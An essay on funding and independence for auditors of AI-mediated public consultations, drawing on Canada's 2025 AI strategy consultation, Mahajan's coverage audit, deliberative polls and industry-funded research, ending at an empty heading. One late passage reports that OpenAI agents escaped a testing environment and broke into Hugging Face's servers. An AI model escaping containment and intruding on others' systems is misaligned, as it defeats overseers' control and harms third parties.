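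Sarbanes-Oxley also formally took the choice of auditor away from managers. It made the audit committee, a group of board members independent of management, "directly responsible" for the auditor (Lamoreaux, Lennox and colleagues, 2018, *Management influence on auditor selection and subsequent impairments of auditor independence*). This is a step towards the investor hiring that worked in the laboratory. But *Auditor Hiring Control* presents evidence that managers stay involved in the hiring. They can also pressure auditors in other ways. In an experiment that Newswise describes, German auditors who felt stronger pressure from a client proposed smaller corrections to its accounts, and American data from 2003 showed a similar pattern. A company or ministry that set up an "independent committee" to choose its auditor could have the same problem if the staff who ran the consultation drew up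 the shortlist.

The third remedy was rotation. Congress required the partner in charge of an audit to change every five years, but not the firm, although three former SEC chairmen had argued for changing the firm too. A new firm has no past decisions to defend, which should interrupt the gradual shift towards the client's view that Moore and colleagues described, but it has to learn the client's business from scratch. *The Impact of the Auditor Selection Process and Audit Committee Appointment Power* (2018) adds that rotation may achieve little if managers have a large say in who comes next. Gujarat's old system supports that doubt. It had a three-year limit, yet auditors still falsified readings on a large scale. Each auditor needed another plant to hire it after the three years were up, and a reputation for leniency helped it get that work.

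### Four ways to pay for the audit of a consultation

The sponsor could hire the auditor itself, which is quick and lets it choose somebody who knows the subject. If the bias works as it did at S&P, it may do little harm in a minor consultation and a lot in one that threatens the sponsor's plans. The sponsor can reduce the risk by publicly naming a single auditor before the replies come in, paying the whole fee in advance, and promising to publish the report. New York's attorney general secured something similar in 2008, when the rating agencies agreed to require payment upfront. These steps don't remove the auditor's hope of being hired again, which matters most if the sponsor runs a consultation every year.

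Alternatively, sponsors could pay into a pool, and an outside body could assign the auditors. This arrangement has the strongest evidence, with the reservations already given about Gujarat. In 2026 it was also under discussion for AI evaluators, who test models for dangerous behaviour. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool the money so that AI companies stop paying evaluators directly. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that, for now, Anthropic is funding the consulting firm Accenture directly because the work is urgent. Anthropic says that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Anthropic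 and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years.

A pool removes the sponsor's control over the fee but not over access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Experts cited in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. A pool for consultations would therefore need a rule requiring every sponsor to give the same access to whichever auditor is assigned.

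Sponsors may also try to capture the body that runs the pool, rather than the auditors themselves. If contributions are voluntary, a company that provides most of the money can threaten to leave. A compulsory levy prevents that, but whoever decides which auditors are eligible can still influence the result of a fair draw. If ten auditors qualify and three are known to be strict, a random draw gives the sponsor a strict auditor 30% of the time. If the operator then decides that two of the strict ones lack relevant experience, the chance falls to 12.5%. Publishing the list with a reason for every exclusion would make this harder to hide, as would keeping sponsors off the operator's board. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, raised a related concern when he cautioned that a handful of entities should not control AI evaluation.

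Random assignment has drawbacks even when the operator is honest. Scholl objects that it removes the competition meant to make auditors improve their methods, since better work wins them no extra business. Companies dislike it for a more practical reason. When a British watchdog considered creating an independent body to appoint auditors, 75% of the finance directors in a poll reported in Accountancy Age's *FDs shun ‘Big Brother’ selection* wanted to keep the choice themselves. One argued that a company has to be able to replace an auditor who gives poor service. The pool's operator could address this reasonable concern by hearing complaints, provided that a critical verdict doesn't count as poor service.

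When a company sponsors the consultation, paying the auditor with public money means the auditor owes the company nothing. When a ministry is the sponsor, paying from its own budget means the sponsor is still hiring the auditor. Parliament, or another body the ministry doesn't control, would have to hold the funds and appoint the auditor. India's national audit rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) require auditors to be assigned at random and let the government set their fees, but if an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report is final. That may be tolerable in a dispute about a factory's emissions, but if the same rule applied to a government's own consultation, the government could overrule any auditor who found that it had misread the public.

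Finally, the participants could choose the auditor, as investors did in Mayhew and Pike's experiment. Those investors all benefited from an accurate report, but participants in a consultation are on different sides. A majority could pick an auditor who shares its views, much as investors who pay for ratings may get ones that suit them. Participants are also unlikely to pay, so the sponsor or the public would have to. If the sponsor pays, it should hand over a fixed sum before anyone knows whom the participants will choose.

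### Cash can be counted, but opinion has to be interpreted

Summaries of public opinion lack the independent tests available in other fields. An accountant who doubts a company's reported cash can ask the bank. In Gujarat, backcheckers measured the same pollutant at the same outlet, usually within a couple of weeks. A bond rating can eventually be compared with whether the bond defaults. But suppose one auditor reads 500 replies and finds that 12% want AI companies to be legally liable for harm, while another reads the same replies and finds 20%. One of them may have been careless, or they may disagree about whether "companies should answer for this" is a demand for legal liability, which no outside record can settle.

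An outside body could still assign auditors at random and pay them a flat fee. Backchecks would work for some questions. A second reader can confirm that a quotation is genuine, recount the duplicates, or show that the summary omits an objection hundreds of people raised. With extrapolation, a held-out answer gives the true value for that one person and question. But on matters of emphasis, a bonus for accuracy would in practice reward auditors for writing whatever they expected the backchecker to write. If both used the same language model to sort the replies, they could agree closely and both be wrong. Nobody knows how much of Gujarat's 80% fall in false reports would remain with weaker backchecks and no bonus.

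The regulator in Gujarat also had hundreds of plants to audit every year, so auditors built up a track record and the regulator had many chances to catch a bad auditor. A country might hold only a few AI-mediated consultations a year. The regulator could also have a plant's electricity cut off, a penalty nobody can impose on a consultation's sponsor for ignoring an audit.

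## What happened when outsiders checked Canada's AI consultation?

Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy is probably the best case for studying outside checks. The ministry published the responses, and at least five outsiders examined how it had interpreted the consultation. The consultation was itself AI-mediated, so the evidence doesn't depend on an analogy with accountants or factories. But none of the five was an appointed auditor. They acted on their own initiative and checked what they could see.

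In October 2025, the federal ministry Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) asked the public 26 questions about AI policy. *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), ISED's summary of the results, reports over 11,300 participants and over 64,600 responses. Each question received about 2,500 responses on average, so most participants skipped most questions. Quebec has more than a fifth of Canada's population but supplied only 7.6% of the respondents who gave a location. The minister also appointed a task force of 28 experts, who wrote 32 reports.

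### What the ministry says it did

ISED first ran the responses through SimpleSurvey, a survey tool that picks out keywords, topics and sentiment. ISED then built what it calls a "classification pipeline" from four language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned the responses and sorted them into themes and subthemes, and people reviewed the output at several stages. ISED used that output to draft the summary and copied some passages directly from it.

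According to ISED, the pipeline had "at least a 90% success rate" in categorising responses. ISED reports this as a result, though Mahajan, whose audit comes later, describes it as a target. If the rate held for all 64,600 responses, the pipeline could have miscategorised up to about 6,500 of them. ISED does not explain how it measured success or say whether the errors fell mainly on unusual opinions. The figure also covers only categorisation, so the summary could still have left out objections that the models categorised correctly.

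ISED also consulted outside research experts about its method. They suggested a way to use the task force reports to help find minority opinions among the public's responses, which sounds sensible, but ISED does not name them or publish their comments. They would also fail the no-self-review test as auditors, because they advised on the method. ISED describes the result as "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time". The paragraph disclosing that some of the text came from the models appears twice in a row, in almost the same words, which raises doubts about how carefully the text was proofread.

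All four model suppliers had an interest in the policy under discussion. Cohere, a Canadian company, had the most direct interest because ISED was asking how to support Canadian AI "champions". Its chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, also sat on the task force, in the group on safety and public trust. ISED used the same pipeline for the task force reports, so a Cohere model helped summarise advice from a group that included a Cohere executive. Nobody has shown that this changed anything. Using four competing models may have diluted any one supplier's slant, but it would not dilute a slant that all four shared.

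### The critics who read the report

ISED published its summary on 2 February 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026). Criticism followed within days.

In *An Illusion of Consensus*, law professor Michael Geist checked the part about the task force. He had doubted from the start that the task force had enough voices or enough time. He uploaded all 32 expert reports to the AI services ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the major themes and areas of disagreement. After comparing the results with ISED's summary, he thought the summary had softened blunt advice into "government-speak". Some experts thought that grants shielded companies from the market and that government contracts would help them more. Some wanted to regulate quickly, while others feared that broad rules would hurt Canadian firms.

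The two analyses are not directly comparable, because Geist asked his models for disagreements while ISED used its models to identify common themes, and a model usually finds what it is told to look for. Geist also used a product from OpenAI, one of ISED's suppliers. But anyone can check his main examples against ISED's text, and they hold up fairly well. In its section on the experts' views about safety and trust, ISED reports "widespread support" for safeguards and streamlined rules and mentions no dispute. It also lists grants and procurement reform together without mentioning that some experts preferred one to the other.

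BetaKit, a Canadian technology news outlet, used a simpler method: it gave a human reporter all 348 pages of the task force submissions, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Engagements on Canada's Next A.I. Strategy*. A person can read that much in a few days, so ISED hardly needed a language model for the submissions, though the 64,600 public responses would take far longer to read. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* called ISED's method for extracting the takeaways unclear and observed that the takeaways echoed much of what the minister and prime minister had already been advocating. The overlap is suggestive but proves little, since the public may have agreed with them.

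In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, mainly criticized the method. ISED had not disclosed its prompts, its classification criteria or its procedures for human review. It also had not explained why it needed four models, three of them American, or given respondents a way to keep their answers out of the models. Attard-Frost also complained of a "false consensus", because ISED reported calls for robust regulation alongside calls for speedy adoption without saying how common each was, which a minister choosing between the two would want to know.

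Attard-Frost is a fellow of Amii, one of three national AI institutes that several task force reports recommended strengthening through the strategy. This criticism therefore went against any interest Amii had in pleasing the ministry.

Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, compared the body of ISED's summary with its conclusion, a check that requires no data. Scassa is a law professor and a colleague of Geist's, and she had earlier called the process a "mad rush to a largely predetermined conclusion". She found repeated calls for regulation in the body, including "strict regulation" of generative AI with penalties, while the conclusion reported a "general consensus" on certification, audits and AI literacy. She thought this consensus was rather convenient for a government already heading that way. She slightly overstated the contrast, because the conclusion also mentions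 strict liability laws, under security, but it does omit the demand for strict regulation and penalties.

### A rival consultation

Some critics thought the consultation was beyond repair. In October 2025, over 150 individuals and organisations signed an open letter asking for more time, a more representative task force and a rewritten survey. The civil society groups behind the letter said they would boycott the consultation, and several signatories set up a "People's Consultation on AI", which took submissions until 15 March 2026, according to Citizen Lab's *People's Consultation on AI Now Accepting Submissions* (2026). Canadian Lawyer's *People's Consultation on AI offers alternative to 30-day public consultation* reports that the organisers objected that ISED's questions focused on AI's economic benefits and that software, not officials, was assessing the answers.

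Their complaint about the questions has some basis. ISED asked what would make Canada's AI companies "own the podium" and how to "accelerate" adoption. It also asked about risks, but it didn't ask in any of its 26 questions whether Canada should adopt AI more slowly.

The rival consultation can't be used to check whether ISED summarised its own responses fairly, because it collected different ones. Its organisers openly want strong regulation, and people who agree with them are more likely to take part. But it could reach people missing from ISED's data. If the boycotters didn't respond to ISED, even a perfect summary of the 64,600 responses would understate opposition, and an auditor who only compared the summary with the responses would miss this.

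### How Mahajan measured the summaries

Mahajan's is the only statistical audit among these checks. Its first version, from April 2026, covers two topics, "education and skills" and "safe AI and public trust". ISED summarized each topic in six sentences.

Mahajan combined each person's answers on a topic into one text and removed texts that were very short, mostly in French, near-duplicates or off-topic. This left 2,496 texts on education and 2,757 on trust. An embedding model then turned each text and each summary sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists are, with 1 for a perfect match.

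Each person's coverage score is the similarity between her text and whichever summary sentence comes closest to it:

coverage = the highest of the six similarities

Suppose a teacher's text has similarities of 0.30, 0.35, 0.41, 0.58, 0.44 and 0.39 with the six sentences. Her coverage is the highest of these, 0.58. Using only the best match is reasonable because nobody expects all six sentences to be about her.

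The score measures closeness of meaning only roughly. In Mahajan's example, a participant writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession, and this becomes "concerns about job displacement" in the summary. The score drops, although the summary arguably covers the participant's point. The score can also be too high when a summary misrepresents a view, because a demand for AI in schools and a demand to keep it out share a subject and most of their words. Mahajan therefore treats low coverage as a reason to investigate rather than as proof that the summary left someone out.

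To get a baseline for the 0.58 score, Mahajan drew six participants at random, treated their texts as if they were the six sentences of a summary, and recalculated everyone's coverage. Over 2,000 such draws, the official summaries scored 9.1% below the average draw on education and 8.0% below it on trust. Taken at face value, this means the ministry could have represented the public better by choosing six submissions at random.

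### Who counted as excluded

Mahajan counted a participant as "excluded" if that person's coverage was more than one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread) below the average. By this definition, ISED's summaries excluded 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust.

These percentages say almost nothing about the summaries. In a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, about 16% of values always lie more than one standard deviation below the average. If ISED had written a much better summary that raised everyone's coverage by 0.1, the average and the threshold would both have risen by 0.1, and exactly the same people would have counted as excluded. Mahajan also tried other thresholds, and the results again stay fairly close to the bell curve:

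| Threshold | Share below it in a normal distribution | Education | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations below average | 30.9% | 31.8% | 26.4% |
| 1 standard deviation below average | 15.9% | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| 2 standard deviations below average | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.6% |

The useful evidence is who fell below the threshold. Software sorted the education texts into nine groups and the trust texts into seven. If low scores were unrelated to opinion, roughly 16% of each group's members would have fallen below the threshold. Instead, the share was 78.6% in the group labelled "Critique of EdTech" (technology for schools) and 88.1% in the one labelled "Distrust in oversight", while some groups had almost nobody below the threshold. The ranking of the groups stayed the same whichever threshold Mahajan used.

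ISED's summaries support this finding better for education than for trust. The education summary mentions "cognitive dependency" as a concern but never reports that anyone rejected the technology. The trust summary reports that many people "expressed strong skepticism toward generative AI", so it did acknowledge distrustful people, whatever their scores.

Writing style may also explain part of the gap. The shortest fifth of texts scored about 0.04 lower than the others after Mahajan adjusted for several other features of the writing, so a curt refusal may score badly because of its length. Of the 2,392 people who wrote on both topics, 154 were below the threshold on both, nearly three times as many as expected by chance. Mahajan takes this as a sign that some people's writing style makes them hard for AI summaries to represent. But people who distrust AI in schools probably distrust it elsewhere,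 so the overlap could equally reflect their opinions.

The choice of embedding model matters more for individuals than for groups. When Mahajan swapped in two other models, their results matched the first model's for 86% to 91% of participants. Agreement is high partly because most people are above the threshold under any model. If each model flags 16% of people, then at this level of agreement 28% to 43% of those flagged by one are not flagged by the other, so it would be rash to tell a particular participant that the summary excluded her.

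### The result that changed sign

In a later abstract, Mahajan drops the claim that the official summaries did worse than chance and reports that their average coverage was higher than that of random text of exactly the same length. Whether the difference is statistically significant depends on the embedding model.

The abstract doesn't explain the reversal, but the new baseline is the most likely reason. The first version compared single sentences of official prose with whole submissions, each of which could contain answers to three questions. A longer text can contain more ideas, so it is more likely to resemble someone else's. Matching the length removes that advantage. The number of texts is still 5,253, so a different set of responses probably doesn't explain the change.

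The new result is only weak evidence in favor of ISED's summary. A careful summary should comfortably beat random text from participants, and under some embedding models this one may have beaten it by luck. However, the random text has an advantage in this comparison because it is written in the participants' own style, and the ministry's summary is not.

The finding about groups held up, as low coverage still clusters around criticism of educational technology and distrust of technology and oversight. Mahajan also added a more practical test, building summaries of the official length from passages in some of the submissions and scoring them on submissions not used to build them. These summaries had better coverage than the official ones, both on average and among the worst-covered people. So ISED could have covered more opinion in the same space, at least by this measure. But the test summaries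 were built to score well on coverage, and a minister may find a string of excerpts harder to use than six plain sentences.

### The auditor's own choices

An auditor reporting to a minister in April would have told her that her ministry did worse than a lottery. After a few changes to the method, that was no longer the finding. Mahajan did not invent or hide anything. The first version describes the baseline openly, and anyone who knew what to look for could have objected to it.

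A close reader could have found other problems. The first version gives the sample as 5,253 respondents, but it also reports that 2,392 people wrote on both topics. Subtracting them leaves 2,861, the figure in the later abstract. In the results, assertive writing raises a participant's coverage, but the discussion lists it as a cause of exclusion. Mahajan also argued that the summaries' vocabulary was "inconsistent with good-faith compression", because they contained fewer than a fifth of the participants' key phrases. But each summary had only 30 key phrases, against more than 2,200 in the submissions on each topic, so any six-sentence summary would probably have failed that test.

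The audit itself excluded 154 texts because they were in French, an official language of Canada, so it can't show how well the summaries served people who wrote in French. It used OpenAI models to compare texts, judge whether borderline ones were on topic, and name the groups, although OpenAI had also supplied one of ISED's four models. Mahajan also offers an open-source tool for running such audits, which gives him a modest interest in finding that governments need one.

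The audit still has value, but these problems suggest that an auditor should set the baseline and threshold before seeing the results, and that a second person should look for flaws in the method before anyone acts on it. Mahajan's finding about dissenting groups is more believable because it held up under a change that overturned the main result.

All these checks depended on ISED's decision to publish the public's responses. Geist wrote that the responses had not been posted, but Scassa and ISED say that they were, and Mahajan used them. Scassa credits ISED with sparing people a slow freedom-of-information request. But Attard-Frost warns that the published file contains personal anecdotes and job details that might identify participants, even without names.

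ISED did not publish its prompts or the models' drafts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models or officials dropped the dissent. Mahajan blames the way language models summarise, but the audit compared only the responses with the final text, and people also worked on the text between those two stages.

The critics had no means of making ISED respond. ISED launched the strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026 and describes it as "informed by this consultation" in *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*. The strategy acknowledges public scepticism but concludes that Canadians "need to trust in its promise", according to *Think Twice* by the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives. The Centre, an advocacy group, thinks the government gave these concerns too little attention. A fairer summary might not have changed the strategy, since a government may understand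 an objection and still reject it.

### If the ministry had predicted opinions instead

ISED summarised what people wrote, so the case offers no direct evidence about extrapolation, but some of the lessons should carry over. An auditor of predictions also needs a fair baseline, such as guessing that each person holds the average opinion for her age and region. The auditor also needs a fixed standard for a bad prediction, such as an error of more than two points on a seven-point scale. A threshold set relative to the average error would flag about the same share of people however accurate the predictions were.

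Errors by group matter at least as much as they do in a summary. An average error like the 0.93 points in the abortion survey could hide a model that is off by 0.7 points for nine people in ten and by 3 points for the tenth. If the tenth person is usually a dissenter, the model has the same fault that Mahajan found in Canada.

The coverage score itself doesn't carry over, because it needs a text that the person wrote. This would be a serious obstacle if a ministry used a model to predict the views of people who had boycotted its consultation. They left no answers to test the predictions against, and many would presumably refuse to check the predictions themselves.

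## Can academic researchers audit without depending on the organisations they study?

Academic researchers developed many of the methods a consultation auditor would use. They normally publish how they did their work, so others can find mistakes in it, and they can build a reputation by finding mistakes in other people's work. In 2024 a team published a serious criticism of a well-known study of Facebook. According to University College Dublin, the team's lead author was a graduate student, and Facebook had not asked for the work.

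So academics ought to be good at finding faults and fairly willing to report them. Their weakness is that those who study a company often rely on it for data, money or both.

### An audit of which questions got asked

De and colleagues come closest to an academic audit of a consultation on AI norms. They examined 12 sessions of "deliberative polls", in which a representative sample of the public discusses an issue in small groups and then puts questions to experts. Eight sessions were about American democracy and four were about AI chatbots and agents. The experts have time for only a few questions, so a moderator chooses which to ask, and De and colleagues tested whether the chosen questions represented all the participants.

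The test is called justified representation. If *n* participants get *k* questions, a group of *n/k* people is large enough to deserve one. In the first session 57 people had eight questions, so the threshold was 57/8, or about 7.1 people. A group has a complaint if some participant proposed a question that every member of the group values more than any of them values anything on the list. Software searches for the largest group with a complaint and compares it with the threshold:

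score = size of the largest group with a complaint ÷ (*n/k*)

A score below 1 passes. In the first session the largest such group had six people, which gives 6 ÷ 7.1 = 0.84. The team scored the moderators' lists and four alternatives:

| How the list was made | Sessions passed, out of 12 | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of participants' questions (average of 100 lists) | 0 | 1.08 to 1.46 |
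| Human moderator | 6 | 0.74 to 2.23 |
| Written by GPT-4o (average of 100 lists) | 9 | 0.55 to 1.05 |
| Best of the 100 GPT-4o lists | 12 | 0.28 to 0.58 |
| Best possible choice of participants' questions | 12 | 0.24 to 0.53 |

The average GPT-4o list scored worse than the moderator's in two sessions, so De and colleagues' conclusion that the model's lists consistently beat the moderators' is a little too strong. The best of the 100 lists beat the moderator's in every session, but the team had picked it using the same score, while the moderators were choosing questions to clarify the topic and didn't know about the score.

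Three of the moderators' six failures would also have been passes if the group with a complaint, which had seven or eight members, had been one person smaller. Software guessed what people valued from the wording of their own questions, so these failures could easily be noise. One session of Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots failed much more clearly. It had 293 people and 11 questions, so a group of 27 deserved one, and about 60 people shared a complaint.

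Passing the test doesn't prove much either. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that when seven opinions must represent everyone, two very popular ones may be enough to pass, which leaves the other five unconstrained. Stricter versions of the test exist, and De and colleagues suggest them for future work.

### Who was auditing whom

Three of the paper's six authors list Meta's AI research lab, FAIR, as an affiliation, and the other three are at Stanford. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran all 12 sessions, and the four on AI were Meta's own "Community Forums". The three Stanford authors had also helped write the results report on the 2023 forum. The paper is therefore a self-review, and every author had a tie to one of the two organisations behind the four AI sessions.

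The paper discloses these affiliations, and its findings aren't flattering. Half of the moderators' lists failed, and the worst score came from a Meta forum. But the team risked little by criticising the moderators, because it could offer a remedy, which it has built into Stanford's online platform. The audit covered only the choice of questions. A finding that the forums' conclusions had misrepresented the participants would have been far more awkward for both institutions.

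The paper acknowledges a grant from the US National Science Foundation but doesn't say who paid for the forums. Company money is easier to trace in earlier work. In 2023 OpenAI invited teams to test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that the company gave $100,000 to each of ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. The recipients it lists include Generative Social Choice, the project of Fish and colleagues. One of the project's researchers, Ariel Procaccia, is also one of the three researchers on the later audit with a Meta affiliation.

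Such a tie means that OpenAI has already paid some of the experts who would be obvious candidates to audit its next consultation. The tie does not show that OpenAI influenced the results. Anyone can check the project's proofs, and the terms in Harvard's *OpenAI, Inc. Democratic Inputs to AI* required every team to publish a report.

A company can also shape a field without changing any researcher's views. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose views and methods already suit it and then leaves them alone. The money helps them publish and win promotion, so their approach spreads. A grant for designing public consultations will tend to go to people who think such consultations are worth holding, and these people may be less inclined to conclude that one was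 worthless.

Social media researchers have had longer to develop these ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, a preprint by Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), examined 295 papers in leading journals. It found that 49% had at least one author with a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft that the journals' rules would require them to disclose. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. Only 21% of all authors had one, but almost all of those with six or more papers in these journals did. The definition of a tie is broad enough to include co-writing a paper with a company employee, and the preprint did not test whether the tied papers were less accurate. Still, a sponsor looking for a leading expert with no ties would have had very few to choose from.

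### Does the money change the findings?

Medicine has much better evidence on this than either field. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review, Lundh and others pooled the results of 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies found the product effective 27% more often (plausible range 17% to 37%). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found a product effective, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies' overall conclusions were favourable 34% more often.

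The sponsored studies did as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and better on one of them, keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. This is worrying for consultations because most of an auditor's report would be interpretation.

Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. The data on harmful side effects were too sparse to show anything. Companies might also sponsor more promising products, in which case some of the difference would be real. Nobody has done a similar comparison for audits of public opinion, so the 27% figure can't be applied to them.

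How much control the funder has may matter as well as who pays. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects* found that trials exaggerated a treatment's benefit by 12% on average when there was a high risk that the commercial funder had influenced the work, though according to the paper these results need confirming.

### Meta and the 2020 election

Academics can refuse a company's money and still depend on the company. Seventeen academics refused payment from Meta when they joined its researchers to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election, but Meta paid for the research itself. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) sets out the terms. Meta could reject a study only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings, and the academics had the final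 say over the text.

The project also had an independent observer, the journalism professor Michael Wagner, who spent more than 500 hours watching its meetings. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy. But he wrote in *Science* that the project had "independence by permission", which "is not independent at all" (quoted in Times Higher Education, *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*, 2023).

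*Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023) describes how academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which gives them access to the raw data. The academics in this partnership declined in order to stay independent. They could check the code and watch analyses on a shared screen, but never had individual users' data on their own computers. Refusing employment protected them from financial pressure but limited their access, which is a difficult trade-off for an auditor.

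The academics also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. One team asked for data on who followed whom and understood that it couldn't have them. After *Science* accepted its paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

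Meta also influenced the order of publication. It recommended first publishing the experiments, which its researchers expected to show the smallest effects, and the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. Wagner allows that Meta's reason may have been innocent, since experiments are also the quickest studies to analyse.

Meta and the academics saw the arrangement more favourably. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claims that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team with Talia Jomini Stroud, told Times Higher Education that the project showed the value of giving outsiders access to platforms' data. Wagner agrees that most of the work would have been impossible without Meta. The two sides disagree more about whether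 others should copy the arrangement than about what happened.

A year later the dispute moved to the results. One experiment had compared Facebook's normal feed, ranked by an algorithm, with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The normal feed contained 41% less material from untrustworthy sources, which made the algorithm look helpful. However, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm around the election, intended to make such material less visible, and that the experiment's paper had not reported them. In a separate dataset, the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% over an overlapping period.

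If the emergency changes caused that whole fall and did not affect the other feed, Facebook's usual algorithm would have cut untrustworthy material by about 22%, not 41%. This estimate is rough because the two datasets define "untrustworthy" differently and the periods don't match exactly.

Jackson (2024) reports in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures* that the researchers stand by their results. They had warned in the paper that a different ranking system might give different results. Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions, according to a news report reposted on Slashdot as *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Guess (2024), the paper's lead author, published a correction to it that December, but a correction doesn't by itself settle who was right about the algorithm.

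### Would the usual remedies help?

Preregistration, or publishing a study's plan before collecting the data, would have made Mahajan's change of baseline in the Canadian audit obvious. But the Facebook feed experiment was preregistered, and Meta could still change the algorithm because the plan bound only the researchers. A sponsor would therefore have to register its own choices too, including the model version, the prompts and the rules for discarding replies.

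A plan can also be slanted from the start. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare two of Meta's standards. Researchers usually treat a result as real if chance alone would produce one like it less than 5% of the time, but Meta's staff used 10% when looking for benefits to users' well-being. The election project used a stricter method, so a 2.6% fall in votes for Trump among people who left the platform did not count as significant, though it would have by the 10% standard. The stricter method is good practice when a study tests many outcomes, so the lenient one is more at fault, but someone with no stake in the answer should choose the standard.

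Guaranteed access to data would probably help most, because researchers would no longer have to stay on good terms with the company. Bagchi and colleagues think the European Union's Digital Services Act could provide this for social media if regulators enforce it properly. The sponsor of a consultation can guarantee access without a new law by promising at the outset to publish anonymised replies and to give the prompts and drafts to any qualified team that asks.

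Researchers can sometimes work without the permission of the organisation they study. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people without needing the platform to do it. An auditor could similarly put the sponsor's questions to its own sample. That might show that a consultation was skewed, but it can't show how the sponsor treated the replies it received.

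Replication by a second team has worked well here, since outsiders found the problem with the feed experiment. Outsiders don't always find against the company. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter in *Science*, disputed the claim in another paper from the project that Facebook's algorithm increased ideological segregation. However, the team that criticised the feed experiment relied on a dataset that Meta provided and has not updated since 2022, so its check also depended on the company.

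Funding through an intermediary, such as a research council or a pooled fund, would stop the sponsor from selecting researchers who suit it. But it would not prevent self-review. De and colleagues had public money and still audited sessions that Stanford had run. The intermediary's contacts can also limit which researchers take part. Meta's academic partners already had links to Social Science One, a body involved in giving researchers access to Facebook data, and Wagner thought one could argue that Meta had vetted them in advance.

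None of these remedies makes research faster. The feed experiment ended in December 2020, and the first papers appeared in July 2023. The criticism followed in September 2024, shortly before the next presidential election. About a year after the first four papers, only one more of the promised 16 had come out, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*. Canada's ministry went from its summary to a finished strategy in four months. Mahajan published within that time, but the main result later changed sign.

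An academic auditor could write a short report before the decision and have a second team check it in a week or two, leaving journal review for later. Young researchers would have little reason to volunteer, because a report to a ministry would help their careers less than a paper in *Science*. One of Meta's partners was an assistant professor who needed a delayed paper for a tenure case. The sponsor would also have to accept that the journal paper might contradict the short report after the decision had been made.

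## Can non-profit evaluators and advocacy groups be impartial auditors?

Non-profit organisations can publish without waiting for a journal. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, released a detailed report on the incident in late August, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). By comparison, the Facebook feed experiment took about two and a half years to reach print.

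Technical evaluators and advocacy groups might both offer to audit a consultation. Technical evaluators either test AI systems, as METR and Apollo Research do, or campaign for outside audits, as the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) does. Advocacy groups, such as digital-rights campaigns, unions and trade associations, speak for a cause or for their members.

A technical evaluator could rerun the sponsor's prompts, check whether another version of the model gives a different summary, and search the logs for discarded drafts. It would probably have to hire people who understand surveys and the policy in question, and none of the three evaluators appears to have audited a consultation. An advocacy group knows the policy argument well and would quickly notice if a summary had turned "ban it" into "concerns about regulation", but it usually has few technical staff and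 wants the consultation to reach a particular result.

Technical evaluators can have causes too. If a government asked the public whether AI audits should be compulsory, AVERI would have a position like any other campaigner. METR describes its mission as helping the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, so its staff might notice sooner if a consultation left out people's fears of disaster than if it left out their complaints about chatbots in schools.

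### Where the money comes from

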